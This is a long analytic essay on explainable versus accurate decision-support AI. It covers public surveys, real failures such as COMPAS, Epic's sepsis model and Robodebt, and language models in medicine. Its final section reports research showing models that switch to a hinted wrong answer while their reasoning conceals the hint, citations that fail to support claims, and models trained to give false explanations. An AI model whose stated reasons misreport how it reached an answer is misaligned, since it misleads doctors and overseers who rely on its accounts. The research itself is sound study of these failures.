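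They contrast the medical votes with a survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. That survey, like the one from 1981, didn't ask the physicians to give up any accuracy. Physicians also have their own reasons to want explanations, since they often have to answer for the decision. The jurors were considering explanations for the person affected, so their votes are weak evidence of what a doctor should see.

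The size of the accuracy gap matters even more. Choosing System C over System A would prevent 20 wrong stroke diagnoses in every 100. In the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues, relying mainly on readable rules lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Someone who would give up an explanation to avoid 20 mistakes might not do so to avoid one. The votes are therefore poor evidence that the public would reject an interpretable model that was nearly as accurate as a black box.

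The ICO acknowledges that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy and that jurors heard nothing about how well the systems would cope with changed conditions. The questions may also have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some people from industry who discussed the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

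Some of the difference between medicine and the other fields could also come from the witnesses. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke patients. In the other two cases, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. The juries also disagreed about job applications, with the Manchester jurors splitting evenly among the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry choosing System B.

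### Wanting an explanation and paying for it

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, which measured attitudes to interpretability with and without a trade-off against accuracy. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, "even if it performs accurately". On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a person, so people seem to want explanations from decision support as well as from automated systems.

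Nationally representative samples gave average ratings of about 3.7 when the question used the word "understandable" instead. In another study, people rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when the AI was allocating scarce resources, such as vaccines. A further 261 people rated models with accuracies from 60% to 90% and wanted explanations almost as much from the most accurate model as from the least accurate.

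The results changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 1,344 Americans a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. Higher stakes and scarcity had made people value explanations more, but in this trade-off they strengthened the preference for accuracy.

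People can value explanations and still put accuracy first. A patient with a serious illness has more reason to want both a correct diagnosis and an explanation of it, but if she can have only one, she may choose the correct diagnosis because her treatment depends on it.

The preference for accuracy was also fairly weak. Judging by the published statistics, the average answer was only about 0.23 standard deviations from the middle of the slider, so many people probably leaned the other way. The slider may have favoured accuracy, because an AI that is always right would be useful without an explanation, but a fully explained AI that is never right would be useless. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy as making fewer "mistakes" may have made it more attractive.

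### Recent surveys of patients and the public

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked what kind of AI they would prefer to make a diagnosis, 70% of the 12,563 who answered chose one with "a high degree of accuracy" and a clearly comprehensible decision path over one with "a higher accuracy" and a path nobody could follow. The share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

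In the juries, by contrast, about nine in ten people chose accuracy over explanation for medical uses. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. The patients could choose an explanation and still get high accuracy, and the question didn't specify how much accuracy they would lose. The jurors knew that a full explanation would mean five times as many mistakes. They had also spent days hearing evidence, while many of the patients filled in a form in a waiting room. Because the patients were volunteers, not a random sample, the survey can't give a reliable figure for patients in general, despite its size.

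Busch and colleagues compare their 70% with a December 2019 survey of 926 Americans, *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They report that only 42% of those respondents felt uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. But the two figures measure different things, because a patient can be comfortable with an unexplained diagnosis and still prefer an explained one.

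Other researchers use conjoint analysis. They ask people to choose between products that differ in several ways, then calculate how much each feature affected the choices. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a conjoint survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues about skin diagnosis. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the influence on patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. These percentages depend on the options the researchers include. If every system on offer is between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy will have less influence than if the systems range from 60% to 95%, even if patients care about it just as much.

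The British public also seems to favour explanations when the question is general. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a national survey about eight uses of AI, with a special effort to include people with low incomes or few digital skills and Black and Asian people. According to NatCen, a British social research organisation, the public put explainability ahead of accuracy. Information about how AI makes decisions would make 61% of people more comfortable, and 65% would be more comfortable if they could appeal to a human. Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports research on public-sector AI tools, from cancer prediction to welfare assessments, that also found a preference for explainability over extra accuracy.

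Some people who ask for transparency want to know how developers built and tested a model, rather than how it calculates its output. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), patients in focus groups wanted this information, including whether the model worked for different kinds of patients. A hospital could give it to them even for a black-box model, which fits London's view.

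### What professionals ask for

Some clinicians care less about explanations than the physicians of 1980 did. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), researchers interviewed clinicians about AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most didn't mind whether they could understand how the AI reached its answer, as long as it was guaranteed to be highly accurate. One wanted to know less because there was already too much to deal with. Others compared the AI to their own judgement, which they felt relied partly on instinct. A few wanted explanations because these might reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

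No developer can guarantee that a model will stay accurate, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. A clinician who would accept a black box if its accuracy were guaranteed might therefore reasonably want an explanation from a real model.

Clinicians who want explanations often disagree about what kind. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) tested three explanation formats with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The perfusionists preferred a decision tree to a chart of probabilities or a counterfactual example, and one liked being able to work out a decision from the tree. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), clinicians rated three explanation methods, including SHAP, for how easy they were to understand and act on. No pair of clinicians reached 0.4 for any method on a measure where 0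 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital that chose the format with the highest average rating could therefore still disappoint many of its staff.

Banks have legal reasons to want explanations. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research by Ouren Kuiper and colleagues with banks and their supervisors, and reports that financial institutions treat explainability as a high priority. Legal requirements are one of the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explainability. In a survey about AI in legal practice, where such requirements were weaker, respondents ranked effectiveness first. Górski infers that organisations are much less motivated to explain their systems without legal pressure. Two surveys of different industries can't establish this, but a bank that calls explainability a priority may mainly want to satisfy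 its regulator.

Cost also affects what organisations provide. The ICO held three discussions with data scientists, senior managers and legal staff in March 2019. Some managers thought organisations blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was money. Participants also feared that detailed explanations would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. Customers who ask for an explanation have no reason to consider these concerns.

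### Preferences and better decisions

People's preferences are a poor guide to which design will help them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 20 of 22 assessments reported that clinicians found explanations useful. But saliency maps didn't make the neurosurgeons in the same review significantly more accurate. Participants in the meal experiment also tended to prefer the designs that protected them least from the AI's mistakes. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences could end up with doctors who miss more errors.

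Surveys are better evidence about acceptance. A sepsis alert can't help patients if nurses ignore it, so a hospital needs to know what would make them take it seriously. It should also check what they do once the alert is in use, because they may not behave as they said they would.

Surveys and juries can also help show whether the people a policy affects see it as legitimate. Whether an offender should get reasons he can dispute, even if this makes some decisions less accurate, is partly a question of values, and engineers have no special authority to answer it for everyone else. How much weight public opinion should have is a further ethical question.

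But members of the public can't know how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, or whether an explanation matches the model's calculation. They have to rely on what researchers tell them, and the figures are often invented. A transplant organisation could instead give patients the measured accuracy of the two systems from the kidney study and ask them to choose. Their answers would be more relevant to its decision than a choice between imaginary systems whose accuracy differs by 20 points.

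## The record of systems in use

Most experiments last less than an hour, but a hospital or court may use the same model for years. Journalists, researchers and public inquiries have investigated several systems that harmed people over long periods, and often found the cause. An interpretable model would probably have prevented the harm in some of these cases, but in others the model was already simple enough for anyone to read.

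### COMPAS

COMPAS estimates, among other things, whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it dates from the 1990s and uses 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), told ProPublica for *Machine Bias* that the formula included education and employment, but the company kept the calculation secret.

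This secrecy harmed Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the inputs, but he didn't know how much weight that input had, so he couldn't show how the mistake had affected his score. He faced the board again the next year with the same faulty score, and eventually got parole. With a public formula, he could have worked out the correct score himself. If Rudin is right that COMPAS is simple, disclosing the formula might have been enough on its own.

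Rudin also argues that long questionnaires make such mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

For a rule list that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, the chance of an error is about 3%. But this comparison overstates the chance for COMPAS, because many of the answers don't affect the risk of rearrest it reports. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) lists 28 inputs to the general score, based on the company's documentation, which would make the chance about 25%. The company has said that the score uses only six inputs, which would make it 6%. Outsiders can't check which count is right.

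Short public forms can go wrong too. Rudin and colleagues mention a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. A readable score makes this kind of mistake easier to find, but someone still has to check the entries.

The best-known complaint about COMPAS is that it is biased against black defendants. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

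| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows suggest that COMPAS treated black defendants more harshly. The third suggests that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Both can be true because 51% of the black defendants were rearrested, compared with 39% of the white defendants. When the rates differ this much, an imperfect score can't have equal figures in all three rows.

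Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have removed the racial disparity that ProPublica reported. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger. A public formula would, however, let people debate whether age should count.

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues dispute this. Northpointe's documentation describes a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no earlier offences. These scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that, not by a constant amount.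 A regression that handles age wrongly can make some of the effect of age look like an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted their estimate of the effect of age, adding race to their best model of the remaining score reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506.

This criticism is only partly convincing. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands. The bands are still crude, since they treat a 26-year-old the same as a 44-year-old. Rudin and colleagues also did not have defendants' answers about work, education or drug use, so they could not rule out that these answers partly stand in for race. They present their conclusion, that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, as a hypothesis. Northpointe could have settled the question by publishing the formula.

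ProPublica did publish its data, which allowed someone else to find a mistake in them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the newsroom had kept too many people who were rearrested, which raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the first two rows of the table but lowers the third.

There is good evidence that a much simpler model could have replaced COMPAS. The three-rule list from CORELS was about as accurate on the Broward County data. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got nearly the same accuracy from a linear formula with two inputs, age and the number of earlier convictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found that COMPAS was right 65% of the time, while a logistic regression with five inputs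 was right 68% of the time. On data from two other states, their regression ranked people by risk better when it had ten more inputs, on subjects such as employment and drug use. Two inputs may therefore be too few in some places, but a formula can use more and still be readable.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had used the first version of Epic's sepsis model for several years before outsiders tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

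Much of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. As University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to them. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) shows the effect in a later test on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

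*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the first version of the model was a logistic regression that included antibiotics among its inputs. If the formula had been public, a doctor could have seen that an order for antibiotics raised the score, and would probably have asked early on whether the alert came too late to help.

The second version, released in 2022, is harder to interpret but more accurate. It is a set of boosted trees with 66 inputs. It outperformed the first version at all four health systems in the validation study, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The improvement may not be due to the black-box model, because Epic changed several things at once. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis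 algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company adopted the international definition of sepsis, and all four health systems had tuned the new model to their own patients. A logistic regression with the same changes might have improved as much.

Even the newer figures depend heavily on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. They first used the usual method, which takes one score per stay, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest at any time. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62,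 with 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff deal with alerts as they arrive, so the second calculation is closer to their experience. An interpretable model that updated its score every 15 minutes would need the same test.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Simple formulas that did harm

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. But benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

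Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit of $600 a fortnight. To keep the example simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. It therefore appears that she should have received $450 less in each of them:

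13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but she would have to find old payslips or bank records to prove it. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million to some 373,000 people.

Anyone who knew about the averaging could see what was wrong with it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law. Tribunals also rejected debts based on averaging in 2017, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method. Letters to the public often didn't explain it, so better disclosure would have helped people defend themselves. But the officials in charge needed to act on the objections they had already received, and a more interpretable rule would not have changed that.

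Doctors also used a readable but harmful formula to estimate kidney function. From 1999, the standard American formulas included a multiplier for black patients, because black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine for the same measured kidney function. In the 2009 version:

estimate for a black patient = 1.159 × estimate for another patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level

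A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients can usually start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A white man with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a black man with identical test results had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

The multiplier was in print for more than two decades before a national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021. Its visibility eventually helped, because critics could calculate exactly whom it delayed. The American transplant network later made hospitals recalculate the waiting times of black patients, which gave more than 14,000 of them credit for extra time. Both steps would have been much harder with a neural network that had learned a similar adjustment from other inputs.

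A Dutch case from 2026 shows that a published formula can give wrong results because of errors in the software that runs it. Probation officers used OxRec, a risk score designed at Oxford, about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors. According to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the justice inspectorate found that the software had mixed up the formulas for prisoners and suspects since 2018 and contained wrong figures. About a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk, usually by underestimating it. The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, as a letter from the Dutch government (2026) confirms.

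In Creel's terms, OxRec had functional transparency, but nobody was checking its structural transparency. An officer who worked through a few cases by hand with the correct formula could have found the mistake in an afternoon. OxRec has an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, but the impact assessment field is blank.

### Problems with the target and the data

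American hospitals and insurers have used commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used program in 2019. The program didn't use race, but black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score where the program automatically put patients forward for extra care, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

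The program predicted future medical costs about equally well for black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care, so low costs didn't always mean good health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs, the bias fell by 84%.

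An interpretable model trained to predict costs would have had the same fault, and its weights might have looked sensible, with each extra illness raising the score. Hospitals needed to question the choice of target and compare the scores with patients' health. They could do both with a black box, so this case supports Krishnan's argument that people can often test directly for what they care about.

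Amsterdam had a similar experience with Smart Check, an interpretable model that the city developed from 2021 to flag welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past cases. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, identifies it as an explainable boosting machine. The city found ethnic bias in early tests and corrected it. It also consulted academics and welfare recipients.

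The corrected model still did badly on real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025) reports that the pilot was biased and no more effective than the city's case workers. Some of the bias was against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the city scrapped the system. The pilot showed how the model would treat new applicants, which the readable curves had not. It also limited the harm, because the city compared the model with its staff before using it more widely.

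### An interpretable score in intensive care

2HELPS2B, a seizure score that doctors developed with Ustun and Rudin, is one of the best examples of an optimised interpretable model in clinical use. Many seriously ill patients have seizures that only a recording of the brain's electrical activity can detect. Continuous recording is expensive, and hospitals have too few machines to monitor everyone for days.

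In 2017, Aaron Struck and colleagues published a score that estimates a patient's risk of a seizure. They used the RiskSLIM algorithm to choose the points from more than 5,000 EEG recordings. A neurologist checks for six features. Five are worth one point each, including an earlier seizure and isolated epileptic spikes on the recording. The sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic activity, is worth two. A patient with no points has about a 5% risk of a seizure, one with two points about 27%, and one with six or more over 95%.

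In 2020 they tested it on 2,111 further patients and used the results to suggest how long to monitor patients with each score. To keep the risk of missing a seizure below 5%, patients with no points needed about an hour of recording, those with one point needed 12 hours, and those with two or more needed at least 24 hours. A doctor can use the score in an emergency without a computer and can see which finding accounts for a long recording.

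The validation used past records, so it shows that the score predicts seizures but not that patients do better when doctors use it. The neurologist still does the hardest part, which is recognising the patterns in the recording.

### How failures come to light

These cases are not a representative sample. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their own hospital used it. Amsterdam released versions of Smart Check and data on real applicants after a public records request, as the Pulitzer Center notes. A system whose owner shares nothing could fail for years without anyone noticing. Open systems may look worse than they are because critics can find more of their faults. Systems that work well also attract few investigations.

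The number of known failures therefore can't show whether black boxes or interpretable models fail more often. But a single case can refute a general claim. Robodebt shows that a simple rule isn't necessarily safe, and Rodríguez's case shows that secrecy can stop someone from correcting a mistake.

The cause of a failure sometimes stays unknown. Rudin gives the example of BreezoMeter, a secret model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities during the California wildfires of 2018, when people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin blames the lack of transparency. But outsiders don't know what went wrong, so they can't tell whether an interpretable model would have made the same error.

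Organizations also rarely run a second system on the same cases. Amsterdam compared Smart Check with case workers, and the four health systems compared two versions of Epic's model, but neither tested an interpretable model against a black box trained for the same purpose. A hospital could make that comparison without changing anyone's care. After switching to Epic's second version, the four health systems kept calculating the first version's scores without showing them to staff. They could run an interpretable model in the same way and count the patients that each model would have missed.

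## Language models as decision support

Doctors increasingly take advice from large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language instead of calculating a score for one fixed purpose. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of physicians said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

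OpenEvidence is a tool that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third of the questions were about treatment, and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% were outside the doctor's field, where a bad answer is harder to notice. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company.

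Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on comparing them with black boxes on the same task, which is often impossible when the black box is a language model. A hospital with a table of patient records can train a scoring system and a black box on the same data and see whether the black box predicts better. But a doctor who asks which blood thinner suits a pregnant woman with kidney disease types a few sentences instead of filling in a table, and no small, readable model can answer the question. A language model can answer it and give reasons in fluent prose. The doctor might judge the answer by those reasons or by the sources the model cites, and researchers can try to examine the computation that produced it.

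### Testing the reasons a model gives

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often improves the answer and reads like an account of how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call such an account faithful if it identifies the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it doesn't mention every calculation. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chains of thought, they found that 21.7% depended on the text being faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

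Nobody can see the true causes of an answer directly, so researchers add one and check whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

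faithfulness rate = changed answers with an acknowledged hint / all changed answers

A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rate was roughly 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models with public weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, and grading the same responses differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

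How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" gives the model a hint very similar to the professor's opinion.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a short answer might omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning.

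*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It gave the models a hint that stated only that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Right without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
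| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign of where that answer came from. The study is small, and few others have tried this with medical questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning.

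Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a huge calculation is incomplete. When they allowed models more computation, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole chain of thought as invented. But whether researchers call the omission unfaithful or incomplete, it misleads a doctor who wants to know if her own guess produced the answer.

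Other tests remove something the explanation mentions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time. In one case, GPT-4o-mini answered that a newborn had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the baby's small jaw and cleft palate, which the model had listed, left the answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. Overall, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

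Bolla and colleagues treat the other concepts as rationalisations, but some may have been real reasons. A typical case of a disease can include several findings that are each enough for the diagnosis, so deleting one doesn't change the answer. This might explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% compared with 39.8%). The hint test avoids this difficulty by counting only hints that changed the answer.

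A doctor can still judge a language model's stated reasons as an argument, whether or not they caused its recommendation. If the model recommends a lower dose and cites kidney failure, she can check the patient's blood test and decide whether it justifies the lower dose. If she mentioned her own guess when she asked, she can ask again without it and see whether the answer changes. Both checks take time, and judging the argument requires knowledge that she may lack outside her field.

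### Sources that a user can check

Citations let a doctor check a claim without knowing how the model produced it, if the source exists and supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and retrieved the web pages they cited. They then used another language model to compare each page with the claim it was cited for. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 94% of the pages it cited were relevant, but they supported only 48% of its claims.

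The test may be slightly harsh, because it assumes that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it. Even so, when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A report based on more searching may therefore need more checking, even if it looks more thorough.

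*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of language models' medical answers, depending on the model. A doctor checking a citation also has to find the relevant sentence, which could be anywhere in a long guideline.

Software can make a language model's claims easier to check by showing the exact words that support each one. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Each model received sections of official guidelines and instructions to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The best models' quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%.

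Most of the remaining claims had a basis in the guidelines, but their quotations did not fully support them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. A typical problem might be a quotation that supports the choice of drug but not the dose. The doctor would then have to open the guideline to check the dose, which the quotation should have made unnecessary.

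A model can also cite a source that supports a claim but isn't where the model got it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited that passage instead. The citation changed in this way for 14% of claims on a set of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined another small model and found that whether it cited a document depended heavily on matching names between the document and the question.

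A doctor needs to know whether a cited source supports the claim more than whether the model used that source to produce it. If a current guideline recommends a drug at a given dose, she can rely on the guideline even if the model produced the dose from its training. In that respect, a good citation is more useful than a faithful account of the model's calculation. But citations don't show which sources the model left out or whether the advice fits this patient, so a doctor could confirm every sentence of an answer and still miss a newer trial that contradicts it.

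### What researchers can learn from inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study the numbers it computes between the question and the answer, which sometimes reveals that the model's explanation of its answer is false. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but its explanation described the usual method of adding digits and carrying the one.

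It is harder to show that such methods reveal more than people could learn by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to measure this. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions about cases with ten inputs, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model learned a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the inputs. Some models also learned to explain their tree correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest got no training in explanation.

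Another AI system then received ten of a model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to new cases. In some versions, it also received the model's explanations or the output of one method for studying the model's internal calculations. Relevance patching, one such method, estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. Sparse autoencoders, another, break the model's internal numbers into features that researchers can label. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

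| Information available | True explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Answers and a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but a user wouldn't know whether they were. Relevance patching helped modestly in all three groups. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers did almost as well, getting 76% to 79% right, although it had the advantage of a correct built-in assumption that the rule was a tree. For trees with four inputs, no method got more than 61% right in the group with no training in explanation.

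These models had only 2 billion parameters and followed very simple rules, so the results might not hold for a large commercial model. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also got discouraging results with behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma, a Google model, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. Three methods for reading a model's internal calculations did not help another AI system predict which changes of this kind would affect its behaviour.

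Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could repeat a question with one fact changed and see whether the recommendation changes. A hospital can do this even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. For now, this is a more practical way to investigate a surprising recommendation than studying the model's internal calculations.

### Language models designed to be readable

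Some researchers build interpretability into the language model from the start. In 2024, Chung-En Sun, Berk Ustun and colleagues adapted concept bottleneck models from images to text. Their classifier was about as accurate as black-box classifiers. They also built a version that generates text, but it combined only a few named concepts with a much larger part that had no named concepts.

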